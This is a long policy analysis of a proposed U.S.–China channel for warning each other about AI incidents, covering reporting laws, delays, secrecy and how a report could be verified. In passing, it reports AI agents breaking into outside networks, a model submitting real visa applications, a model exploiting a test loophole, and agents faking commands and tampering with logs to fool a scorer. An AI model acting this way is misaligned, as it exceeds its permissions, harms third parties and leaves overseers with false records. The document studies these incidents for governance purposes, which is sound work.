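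Foreign companies also worry that the Chinese state could use the flaws it collects. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in attacks from China that used previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, but the possibility gives American developers a reason to be careful about what they send to Beijing.

### Can Beijing find out more than Washington?

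Chinese officials have much more power over their AI companies than U.S. officials have over theirs. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include") that the Chinese government has sent CAC and planning officials into AI labs to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Officials with that kind of access can also ask about accidents, whether or not a law requires an answer. California learned of dozens of OpenAI's incidents only through an investigation that ended in a lawsuit.

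The one well-documented case of enforcement partly supports this view. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a very dangerous flaw in its Log4j software, which companies use all over the world. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else on 9 December, and suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on threats. The suspension will have warned other companies to report flaws to the ministry. But one of China's largest technology companies had known of this flaw for at least 15 days before the ministry did, and the reporting rule was less than three months old when the engineer told Apache.

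Fear of punishment can also discourage reporting. Under the 2025 measures, companies and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties if late, incomplete or false reports lead to serious harm. Regulators may reduce or waive the penalty for a company that took precautions and reported on time, but the law firm Linklaters notes that this is at their discretion. An engineer who has already missed a four-hour deadline may decide that it is safer not to report, particularly if nobody outside the company has noticed the incident.

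Short deadlines have failed in China before. In January 2021 an explosion trapped 22 workers in a gold mine in Shandong province. The mine had one hour to report the accident but took about 30. The local Party secretary and mayor lost their posts. Such punishments discourage officials from hiding accidents, but also make them afraid of having one on their record. Officials in Wuhan had also withheld information about early COVID-19 cases. Both secrets came out because people were trapped or sick, so an incident in which an AI agent only copied files would be far easier to hide.

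Secrecy rules could also divert a report from the ordinary route, because incidents that involve state secrets follow separate instructions. The leadership might still learn of these incidents quickly, but the officials who answer American questions might not.

Whoever receives a report must also be able to understand it. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight split among the CAC, the industry and science ministries, the planning agency and others, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes with no power to see a company's most advanced models or internal records. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing of models' safeguards urgently needed to catch up, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on").

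There is little public evidence of how well AI developers comply. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company, but did not say publicly whether it had told the authorities. The exposure happened before the new measures and involved an ordinary security mistake.

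Some Chinese executives think there is not yet much to report. The Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American companies. It also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

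Beijing probably learns of a visible failure at a Chinese power company or bank sooner than Washington learns of a similar failure at an American one. Chinese banks must also send the central bank a brief report of a significant incident within an hour. If an AI agent enters a foreign network unnoticed, China's advantage is mostly that its officials can demand answers once they know what to ask. Neither government can count on its AI developers to report incidents voluntarily.

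### When the developer cannot see the model

All of these duties work only if someone who must report knows what happened, and the developer of an open-weight model often doesn't. DeepSeek can read the logs of a model on its own servers, but it has no logs from copies that others have downloaded.

Suppose a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to run an agent, which then hacks into an American hospital. The Brazilian company has the logs, but Chinese law does not require it to tell the Chinese government, and the model's developer hears nothing. If American officials recognised the model and asked about it, Chinese officials could truthfully say they had no information, and the Americans could easily take this for a cover-up.

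In a milder case, an American firm, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a test environment. Outside testers have a reason to publish what they find, whereas a business has a reason not to report that its agent has broken the law.

Even when a developer learns of a fault in an open-weight model, it can't fix every copy in use. TC260's framework acknowledges this, and also that users can remove or weaken such a model's safeguards. The company behind a closed model can change it for every customer at once, but a warning about an open-weight model would have to reach the people running it, and nobody has a full list of them.

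American open-weight models have the same problem. OpenAI can monitor downloaded copies of its gpt-oss models no better than Moonshot can monitor copies of Kimi, and the same is true of Meta and Llama. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it may never start. China's network rules cover such incidents slightly better, because they apply to whoever runs the affected network. A Chinese bank that suffered a serious incident while using Llama would have to report it, regardless of who trained the model.

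Scott Bessent has said he thinks the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Lee and Hedlin describe one Chinese effort to address the problem, a scheme proposed by the developer Z.ai and the safety group Concordia AI that would sort models into three zones before release. Green models would be considered safe to publish in full. Yellow models would be released in stages, or only through the developer's own service while it assessed them, and red models would wait for a review. During the yellow stage the developer would keep the logs and might catch dangerous behaviour in time, but after publication it would again be unable to see how the model was used.

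Stopping the release of open models altogether would deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A narrower remedy would be to require reports from whoever runs an agent and from the cloud companies that rent out the computers. Criminals would ignore the requirement, but a business that had made an honest mistake would at least know where to report it.

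## How would a warning travel from a lab to the other government, and where could it stop?

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid today, the company could lawfully say nothing. A Chinese company whose agent broke into an American hospital probably could too. If either company did give a warning, it would have to pass through offices in two governments before it reached the engineers who could shut the agent out. Neither government has said which offices those are or how quickly they must act.

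### Following one warning

Suppose an American developer is testing an agent in California, and the agent gets into the control network of a power company in eastern China. It copies some files and doesn't shut anything down, but the flaw it used remains unpatched.

The developer's engineers would first have to notice the incident. They would see odd traffic leaving their network and would need to work out that the destination address belonged to a Chinese power company. No American law requires them to monitor a test while it runs.

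The engineers would tell the head of security, who would bring in lawyers and executives. The lawyers would find no federal duty to report, and California's law would almost certainly not apply, because nobody has died or been hurt. The executives could therefore take as long as they liked to decide whether to report.

If a lab chose to tell the government, it would have to pick an office. After the September summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that most governments have no dedicated AI department, which leaves countries unsure whom to contact, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. An American company has much the same problem at home, where it could call the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.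 It could also write to California's emergency office, which may pass a report to Washington but doesn't have to.

Whoever received the report would have to recognize it as a diplomatic matter and send it to the American contact point. Officials there would draft a message and clear it with other agencies, some of which would want to remove details. A duty officer in Beijing would then have the message translated and find the agency responsible for the grid, which would call the power company.

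The message could still fail at the last step. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread in an Australian inbox for almost 36 hours. The power company's engineers would also need the server address, the time of the break-in and the flaw the agent used. If officials in Washington had removed those details, the engineers would receive only an apology.

### How long would it take?

The table shows the total delay for this case under the rules as of early December 2026, assuming the company volunteers the information. If the company doesn't, the delay has no upper limit.

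| Step | Who acts | Duty to act | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the break-in | Developer's engineers | None | 54 days | 1 day |
| Tell an authority | Developer's executives and lawyers | None, as nobody is hurt | 29 days | 1 day |
| Reach the contact point | Agency that received the report | None | 9 days | 1 day |
| Clear and send a message | American contact point | None published | 2 days | 1 day |
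| Receive it and find the right agency | Chinese contact point | None published | 3 days | 1 day |
| Alert the power company | Agency responsible for the grid | None published | 1 day | 1 day |
| **Total** | | | **98 days** | **6 days** |

The first three figures in the slow case come from the Medicare breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and another 29 to write to the victim, and the Australian government took nine more to inform the prime minister's office and its AI Safety Institute. The other three figures are guesses. Three days for Beijing may be too short, since Carla Freeman thinks Chinese officials can take days or longer to settle on a response to the United States.

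The first two figures in the fast case come from OpenAI's later warning to the New South Wales government, which it sent within 48 hours. The one-day figure for each government step is again a guess, and an optimistic one for rivals that have never tried this.

The slow case takes 92 days longer than the fast one, and 81 of those days pass inside the company. Better monitoring and faster decisions by executives would therefore save far more time than a better phone line. But once a company reacts within two days, as OpenAI did in New South Wales, the two governments cause most of the remaining delay.

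### Who would pick up the phone?

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the talks, are economic officials. They know each other well and can reach their presidents, an advantage most officials would lack in a crisis. But a treasury secretary has no engineers on call to read an AI agent's logs and no regular authority over the companies that hold those logs.

| Candidate | What it offers | What it lacks |
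|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | Bessent's contact with He; access to Trump | AI engineers; authority over labs |
| State Department, with CAISI | A secure notification office for nuclear matters; testing agreements with major labs | Power to make a lab answer |
| Super Intelligence Force | Contact with AI companies and infrastructure operators; access to Trump | Distance from American intelligence |
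| He Lifeng's office | Contact with Bessent; authority to settle disputes between ministries | AI engineers |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Experience of AI diplomacy | Technical expertise |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Technical staff; power over labs; closeness to the leadership | Distance from the Party and its censors |
| The two defence ministries | A working group on crises that has already met | Access to companies' logs |

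Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side with CAISI's support, and that China's Foreign Ministry work with the CAC. State already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats is expected to handle AI models with advanced hacking abilities. CAISI is the government's main point of contact with the leading labs. The Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, has co-chaired a similar dialogue with Britain, but his ministry would need the CAC to explain a technical report.

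This pairing would avoid a mistake the two governments made in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. The same mismatch could be worse on an emergency line, where an engineer at CAISI might send a list of server addresses to a diplomat who does not know which ones matter.

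The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October, is a newer candidate. According to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure providers. Xinhua reported that Bessent is a member. But its head, Jay Clayton, is also the director of national intelligence. Chinese officials would have trouble trusting an innocent explanation from him, and a Chinese lab would be even more reluctant to let its accident reports reach him.

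The two militaries have moved faster than the civilians. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed ways to exchange information promptly, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A military channel makes sense for a stray drone, but it could do harm after an accident at a private lab. If the Pentagon called about an intruder in the Chinese grid, the call would make the intruder look military.

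Whichever office gets the job, the governments should assign it to a staffed desk rather than to a trusted person. Trump has already replaced the White House's cyber director this year after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the channel had depended on that director, Beijing would have needed a new contact.

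Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that weak bureaucratic capacity may constrain the dialogue sooner than mistrust does, because many agencies have overlapping mandates. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department shared the lead on the American side in the 2024 talks, while China brought in its science, planning, internet and industry agencies as support. Each of those agencies could reasonably ask to see a warning before it was sent.

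### Promises, powers and deadlines

If either government promised to send warnings, it would be promising information that its companies hold and don't have to share with it. The U.S. government could therefore break its promise without knowing it. If China discovered that an American AI agent had been in its power grid for two months, it would see only that no warning had come, and couldn't tell whether the U.S. government had known.

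The two governments also have unequal power over their companies. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports Bessent's statement on *The Axios Show* that government reviews of American models are voluntary, though the administration reserves the right to step in if a lab goes ahead despite safety concerns. The CAC can send officials into a Chinese lab. If Beijing asked about an intrusion, an American official might truthfully answer that the company had not told the government, and Chinese officials used to getting answers from their own companies might not believe it. If Beijing gave the same answer, Washington would probably assume that Beijing had not wanted to ask the company. That assumption could also be wrong, since China's industry ministry spent at least 15 days unaware of a flaw that Alibaba Cloud had found.

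Company reporting deadlines, which run from a few hours in China to 15 days in California, are also too slow to stop an intrusion like the one at the Medicare portal, which was over within about an hour. Even in the fast case, a warning would take six days, so stopping an attack in progress will still depend on the victim's own defences. A warning that arrives after a week can still get the flaw fixed before someone else uses it, and can explain the traces of the intrusion before an investigator in Beijing draws the wrong conclusion.

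### Why a company might keep quiet

The most obvious reason a warning might stop at the lab is liability. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident within four months of the company's announcement, and the complaint draws on what OpenAI told investigators. A lawyer who has read it will hesitate to describe an accident to an official in writing.

Listed companies also have to worry about shareholder lawsuits. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, and a report to an agency is a dated record of what executives knew. If Google told an official in May that its model had entered a foreign power grid, and its share price fell when a newspaper revealed this in September, shareholders' lawyers would ask to see the report. This risk gives executives a reason to delay reporting until they are sure the incident was minor, which can take weeks.

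A useful report also contains trade secrets. It may describe what the agent could do, how the company set up the test and which safeguard failed. Competitors would like to know all of this, and the channel leads to the government of China, whose leading AI companies are the American developers' closest rivals. Chinese companies have a similar fear, because their reports could reach the U.S. government, which decides which chips they may buy and has accused some of them of distillation.

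Some companies do publish bad news. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China*, published by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, reviewed thirty AI companies. It found that 60 per cent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers. But much of this kind of reporting is about criminals and spies who misused a product. Exposing them makes a company look vigilant, while admitting that its own agent hacked someone would make it look careless, so the 60 per cent probably overstates how many would voluntarily report an accident.

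### Why a government might keep quiet

No company had to report one of the most dangerous AI incidents of 2026, because the system belonged to the U.S. military. An AI model that combined secret and public intelligence wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that staff caught the error only after aircraft had taken off with armed personnel who were preparing to intercept the ship. This seems to be the false report that Erica Lonergan says nearly started a war.

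The public learned about it months later, when CNN reported it in September. To warn Beijing at the time, Washington would have had to admit that it had been about to board a Chinese ship, and perhaps reveal how it was tracking the ship. Laws requiring companies to report incidents would not make such an admission easier.

Secrecy could also delay a warning about a purely civilian accident. Before telling Beijing which flaw an AI agent had used to enter a Chinese power grid, American officials would want to be sure that no U.S. intelligence agency was using the same flaw. If one was, the warning would end the agency's access, and a senior official would have to decide whether to accept that loss. Chinese officials would face the same choice over a flaw in American equipment.

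Embarrassment and domestic politics could also stop a warning. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force*. He has since spoken of "joint guardrails", but a junior official would still hesitate to propose telling Beijing about an American lab's mistake.

Elmgren and Koh offer a partial answer to this reluctance. They would limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. They also propose a standard form, which the two governments could base on the OECD's reporting framework and public incident databases. If agencies agreed in advance which fields they could share with the other government, an official could clear a routine warning in an hour. The form would not have helped with the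 ship, because the facts themselves were embarrassing.

### Does domestic reporting have to come first?

Paul Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting systems would have to come before any threshold for notifying the other country. The slow case supports his view, since most of the delay occurs before any official knows about the incident. But a government can also learn of an incident from the victim, its intelligence agencies, or something a company or researcher has published.

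The victim may be the fastest source of a warning. A Chinese power company that detected a serious intrusion would have to report it within an hour, so Beijing could ask Washington about it the same day, months before the American developer in the slow case had said anything. This works only if the victim notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did and most of the other known victims did not.

Intelligence agencies might notice an incident that the victim missed. An American agency monitoring Chinese networks could see an American AI agent arrive there, but it could hardly tell Beijing how it knew. Intelligence is therefore more useful for prompting a government to question its own companies than for supplying the details of a warning.

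The public learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face incident only a day after the company identified it. In the Medicare case, the public waited at least 96 days. The Federation of American Scientists argues that existing public databases of AI incidents are too limited in scope and reliability for government use, though they help the public hold companies to account.

A foreign company can learn of a leak if the data happens to reach it. According to Brown, Bessent told *The Axios Show* that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. Bessent thinks the incident helped persuade Beijing of AI's power.

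Triolo is right that neither government could reliably warn the other of an unnoticed break-in without better reporting at home. He is less convincing if he means that the two governments should wait for that reporting before opening a channel. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor information on either side could cause confusion, but they argue that a channel takes time to build and that waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long. A channel that mainly carried questions from victims could open at once, and officials would learn from each unanswered question what their own companies had failed to tell them.

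### Closing the reporting gap

The most direct remedy is a federal law that requires developers to report accidents and bars officials from using a promptly filed report against the company that sent it. The two bills in Congress contain parts of this. For a warning to reach Beijing, the law would also have to let the Commerce Department pass the technical facts to the contact point and specify what the department must leave out.

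In the slow case, such a duty would save less time than faster detection. Replacing the developer's 29 days of deciding with a 72-hour deadline would cut the total from 98 days to 72. Noticing the break-in within a day would cut it to 45, and both changes together would cut it to 19. A reporting law therefore needs a monitoring rule alongside it, or companies that monitor less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

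Legal protection would make it harder for victims to win a lawsuit against a careless company, and critics may object to it for that reason. It is probably still justified for accidents that could frighten a nuclear power, because a few days' delay in the warning could do more damage than a failed lawsuit.

The bigger obstacle is that a lasting duty to report needs Congress, since a new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Clayton's task force will review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. But according to The Standard, its charter calls for improvements "under existing authorities", so it may do little to create a new duty.

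A larger role for the national AI institutes would not need a new law. CAISI could ask the labs it already works with to add accident reports to their testing agreements. Brookings argues more broadly for permanent ties between technical experts in the two governments, who would meet regularly and contact each other about urgent events. Engineers who had already compared testing methods could judge more quickly whether a warning was serious.

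The plan's weakness is its reliance on goodwill. CAISI has access because companies agree to it, and some might say less if they thought their reports would go to Beijing. A written rule that only server addresses, times and the state of containment could be shared with China would reduce that fear but not remove it. CAISI also has no exact Chinese counterpart. The CAC can question labs but is a regulator and censor, and many of China's best safety researchers work at institutes with no inside access to companies. China does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024.

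Direct lines between labs would be the quickest option. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened within a day of sharing information. The Straits Times reports that the proposed channel does not include the private sector. Godek and Elmgren propose adding industry representatives to the working groups of a standing U.S.–China dialogue, where they could at least meet each other under official supervision.

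American lawyers would have reasons to object to a direct line between labs. In June, the U.S. government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and it still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A company might fear that giving a foreign lab a detailed account of how such a model attacked a network could violate the same rules. A Chinese company could break Chinese law by giving a foreign organisation the details of an undisclosed software flaw. Also, if an American agent breaks into a Chinese power grid, the victim is the grid's operator, not a lab such as DeepSeek. A line between labs is mainly useful when both use the same faulty testing tool or when one of them recognises the other's agent.

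It would make more sense for the developer to write to the victim directly, while its government separately tells the other government that nobody ordered the intrusion. In the fast case, the power company would have the technical facts after two days instead of six. The government's message could come later, because it is meant to keep the other government from misreading the intrusion, and the victim could start fixing the security flaw without it. Anthropic reached two of its three victims within three days of finding the break-ins, without any government's help.

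A Chinese grid operator might well take an unexpected email from an American AI company for a trick. The company could instead write to China's national computer emergency team, which already receives the country's public incident reports by email. That inbox could fail as the Australian one did, unless the American contact point also called Beijing to confirm the message was real.

Neither arrangement would be enough if an agent copied itself to servers around the world. Kahn doubts that a hotline would help much in that case, beyond giving the other country some time to protect its banks. He is probably right, because the owners of those servers would have to delete the copies, and they would be spread across dozens of countries, most of them not on any list in Washington or Beijing.

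## Can either government check what the other reports?

Each government could check only part of what the other reports. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power grid by accident, Chinese engineers could probably confirm the break-in from their own records. To confirm that it was an accident, they would need records that only the American developer holds. They would also have almost no way of knowing whether Washington had kept quiet about other break-ins. The September 2026 texts contain no provision for checking any of this.

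### Did it happen as described?

A victim can often check the basic facts of a warning on its own. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department could compare this account with the applications on its own servers, but it depended on Anthropic, which had the test records, to explain why the model had submitted them.

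*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to check that information from another state is authentic. The receiving state can test the information directly, question the people who produced it, examine the process behind it, or compare it with what its own intelligence services know. For a warning about an AI incident, a direct test is the easiest. If Washington gives a server address and a time, the grid's engineers can check their records for them.

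The victim can also test a report by withholding some of what it knows. Beijing could ask Washington which files the agent copied and compare the answer with what its own engineers had found. A correct answer would show that Washington had access to the intruder's records. But a government that had ordered the break-in would also have those records and could answer just as easily.

### Was it an accident?

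*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes three things *who did it* can mean when an AI agent is involved: the state whose system acted, whoever deployed the system, and whoever commanded the deployment. Proving one of these does not prove the others. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, an influential study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, tracing an operation to a state's government computers is usually not enough evidence to attribute it to that state.

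The victim's own records are little help here. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to their owners, points out that when an agent probes a system, the system's owner sees a list of requests but not who is running the agent. Investigators have often recognised human hackers by their habits, such as reusing code from earlier attacks. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that this could become much harder as different groups adopt AI agents and their techniques converge.

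Governments also have to rule out explanations other than accident and attack. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how analysts might detect loss of control from public information, lists four explanations for strange behaviour by an AI system. The system may be pursuing something its developer did not want, an outsider may have compromised it, it may be working normally in unusual conditions, or a company may be staging the behaviour for commercial reasons.

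The most revealing record is probably the instruction a person gave the agent, which would show intent if it was to enter a particular control network but would suggest an accident if it was to solve a test exercise. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that existing technical tools for AI governance do not log how specific a person's goal was. Cooperative platforms could start logging this, although the paper acknowledges that people could game the record.

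Many instructions would fall between those two examples. Suppose an American military unit told an agent to find weaknesses in the software that Chinese power companies use, and the agent then broke into a live grid. Washington could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the break-in, but Beijing would have good reason not to regard it as an accident.

A high degree of autonomy doesn't show that an incident was accidental either. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people mainly chose the targets and decided when to take the data. Some experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought the company had overstated the model's share. If the estimate was right, the logs of this deliberate attack would consist almost entirely of the model's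 decisions.

According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, voluntary guidance from three American agencies in October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its limits without direction from an operator or an adversary. Engineers can use this definition once they know the cause, but a foreign victim can't use it while still trying to find out whether anybody directed the agent.

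Checking such reports would be difficult even for a court that can demand documents. Some legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (*AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, 2026) that criminal investigations of the American break-ins would face an extremely high burden of proof, partly because nobody has evidence that the developers built their models to hack other networks. A government in a crisis has less time than a prosecutor and no power to make a foreign company hand over its files.

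### What went unreported?

It is harder for a government to prove that it has reported every incident than for the other side to check one it has admitted. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may struggle to show that it lacks one. Similarly, even if Washington pointed to every warning it had sent, Beijing would not know whether there had been other incidents.

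In some kinds of agreement, inspectors can check a government's reports by counting something finite, such as AI chips. If they know roughly how many chips a country has, and can account for how most of them are used, only a few are left for secret work. Inspectors can't count incidents this way, because an agent can break into a foreign system in an hour using very little computing power, and the record of it may be stored among those of billions of ordinary runs.

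The government may also be wrong without knowing it. Until OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, an American official could have honestly told Australia that there was nothing to report.

A government could still estimate how much the other side leaves out. Suppose Chinese investigators, working alone, traced ten intrusions to American AI agents, and Washington had already reported six of them. Beijing might guess that Washington reports about 60 per cent of such intrusions. The true share would probably be lower, because the intrusions a victim can find are also the ones a developer is most likely to notice. Beijing would also have to keep its own list secret, or Washington could report whatever was on it.

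If the allegations in California's lawsuit are right, OpenAI had made public only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents it described to investigators. California could investigate because it has legal authority over the company. China has no such authority over OpenAI, and the United States has none over DeepSeek's operations in China.

### What research on AI verification can offer

Research on checking international AI agreements has grown quickly, but most of it concerns how states build and run large models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Its examples include the properties of a training run, safety test results, the amount of computing power, and how people use a finished model. One sample claim in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is that a set of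 computers is only running models, not training them.

*Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, recommends tracking AI chips and describes ways to rule out large training runs. The longer paper behind it, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), argues that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that are not ready. These methods would help if the two countries agreed to limit the size of their models. But an inspector could not learn from counting chips whether an AI agent running in a data centre had broken into a hospital's computer systems.

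Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They designed these to oversee thousands of chips running for months and deliberately excluded smaller activities, which would include a single runaway agent. Much of the hardware-based approach also still needs research and testing.

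The other three ways are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They depend on people and could apply to incidents. An engineer who knows that her company hid a break-in can reveal it without any new technology. But as Baker and colleagues note, whistleblowing depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the staff lie. Only a handful of engineers may know about an accident, and one who told a rival government might well face prosecution at home. A domestic regulator is a more realistic recipient, but then the other country must trust the regulator to pass the news on.

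Public traces could reveal some of what remains. Outside researchers found the AI agents' posts on the German wiki and the activity on American government websites without access to the developers' records. But *Signals in the Noise* warns that a capable agent could do quickly what takes human hackers much longer, which would leave analysts with less of the slowly accumulating evidence they normally use.

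Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort. They rate the chance of verifying a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies as "no" today and "maybe" after the same effort. They consider agreements to share knowledge of AI risks verifiable now if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, but they say that proving such information is complete could be extremely difficult or even impossible.

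### How much should a warning change the victim's mind?

Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI said in Channel 4 News's *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a channel "to convince each other" that an agent had hacked on its own. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief from new evidence, shows how convincing a message could be. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

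Suppose a government finds 100 intrusions by the other country's AI agents, of which 80 are accidents and 20 are attacks. The other government reports 64 of the accidents (80 per cent) and falsely reports 10 of the attacks (half) as accidents. Of these 74 notices, 64 are true, so a notice raises the chance that an intrusion was an accident from 80 to about 86 per cent. Of the 26 intrusions without a notice, 16 are accidents, so the lack of a notice lowers the chance to about 62 per cent.

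In general, with *A* for an accident and *N* for a notice:

P(A given N) = P(N given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(N given A) × P(A) + P(N given attack) × P(attack)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.86. A notice changes the estimate so little because attackers send one almost as often as honest governments do. If attackers also sent one 80 per cent of the time, the victim would learn nothing from it.

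Now suppose that each notice must include evidence that is hard to fake, and that this cuts the share of attacks that produce a false notice from 50 to 5 per cent, or one of the 20 attacks. A notice then raises the chance that the incident was an accident to about 98 per cent, and silence lowers it to about 46 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Accidents notified | Attacks with a false notice | Chance of accident beforehand | After a notice | After silence |
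|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice without evidence | 80% | 50% | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Notice with evidence | 80% | 5% | 80% | 98% | 46% |
| Crisis, without evidence | 80% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 9% |
| Crisis, with evidence | 80% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Developers miss most accidents, with evidence | 20% | 5% | 80% | 94% | 77% |

In the crisis rows, the victim already thinks an attack is four times as likely as an accident, perhaps because the two countries are in a confrontation over Taiwan. An assurance without evidence leaves it 71 per cent sure that it is under attack, while an assurance with evidence makes it think an accident is more likely.

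Good evidence also has a drawback, because it makes silence look more suspicious. In the second row, 16 accidents still go unreported, and the victim thinks each of them is more likely to be an attack than not. Many would be accidents that the developer hadn't noticed. The last row is probably closer to the record of 2026, when developers often took weeks or months to notice. If both governments understand that most accidents go undetected, silence should barely change how likely they think an attack is.

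The example also assumes that asking for evidence does not discourage honest senders. If it did, and they gave notice of only half of all accidents, an incident with a notice would still be about 98 per cent likely to have been an accident, but 40 of the 80 accidents would go unexplained instead of 16.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Four kinds of evidence could accompany a notice. Each would tell a rival something its sender would rather keep private.

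| Evidence | What it could show | What a rival could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | The agent's instructions and each step it took | The agent's abilities, the flaws it used, the developer's test methods | The agent, the developer or a government may have altered them |
| Model records | Which version ran, when, and with what safeguards | The existence and weaknesses of unreleased models | The same model could have run on a deliberate order |
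| Joint forensic work | Whether the developer's and the victim's records match | The layout and defences of the victim's network | Matching records don't show who wanted the break-in |
| Report by an outside evaluator | Whether logs, test plans and staff accounts agree | Little, if the evaluator shares only its conclusions | The developer may limit what the evaluator sees |

Agent logs, the obvious place to start checking a report, can be false even if no person has falsified them. Some of the agents at Hugging Face tampered with logs and also made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. Such faked commands appeared in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research reviewed, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a developer that passed on those logs in good faith would still have given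 Beijing a partly false account.

People could alter logs too, but a developer can make this harder. Each day it could run its logs through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and give the string to an outside body. The string reveals nothing useful about the logs, but changing even one letter of them would produce a different string. If the developer later had to show the logs for one day, anyone could check that they were the same files. Harack and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a state commits to a record now and lets the other side inspect it later.

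This would stop a government from inventing an innocent-looking log after the victim complained. It wouldn't show that the log was accurate when the developer saved it, or that the developer had saved every log. It would also work only if the developer had started doing this before the incident.

An examiner could also rerun the model on the logged inputs and see whether it produced the same steps. This is difficult because AI models involve some randomness, and small differences between computers can change an output. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation. But the examiner would need access to the model, which no American developer would give to a Chinese official. A successful rerun would also show only that the model took those steps when it received those inputs, not why somebody had provided them.

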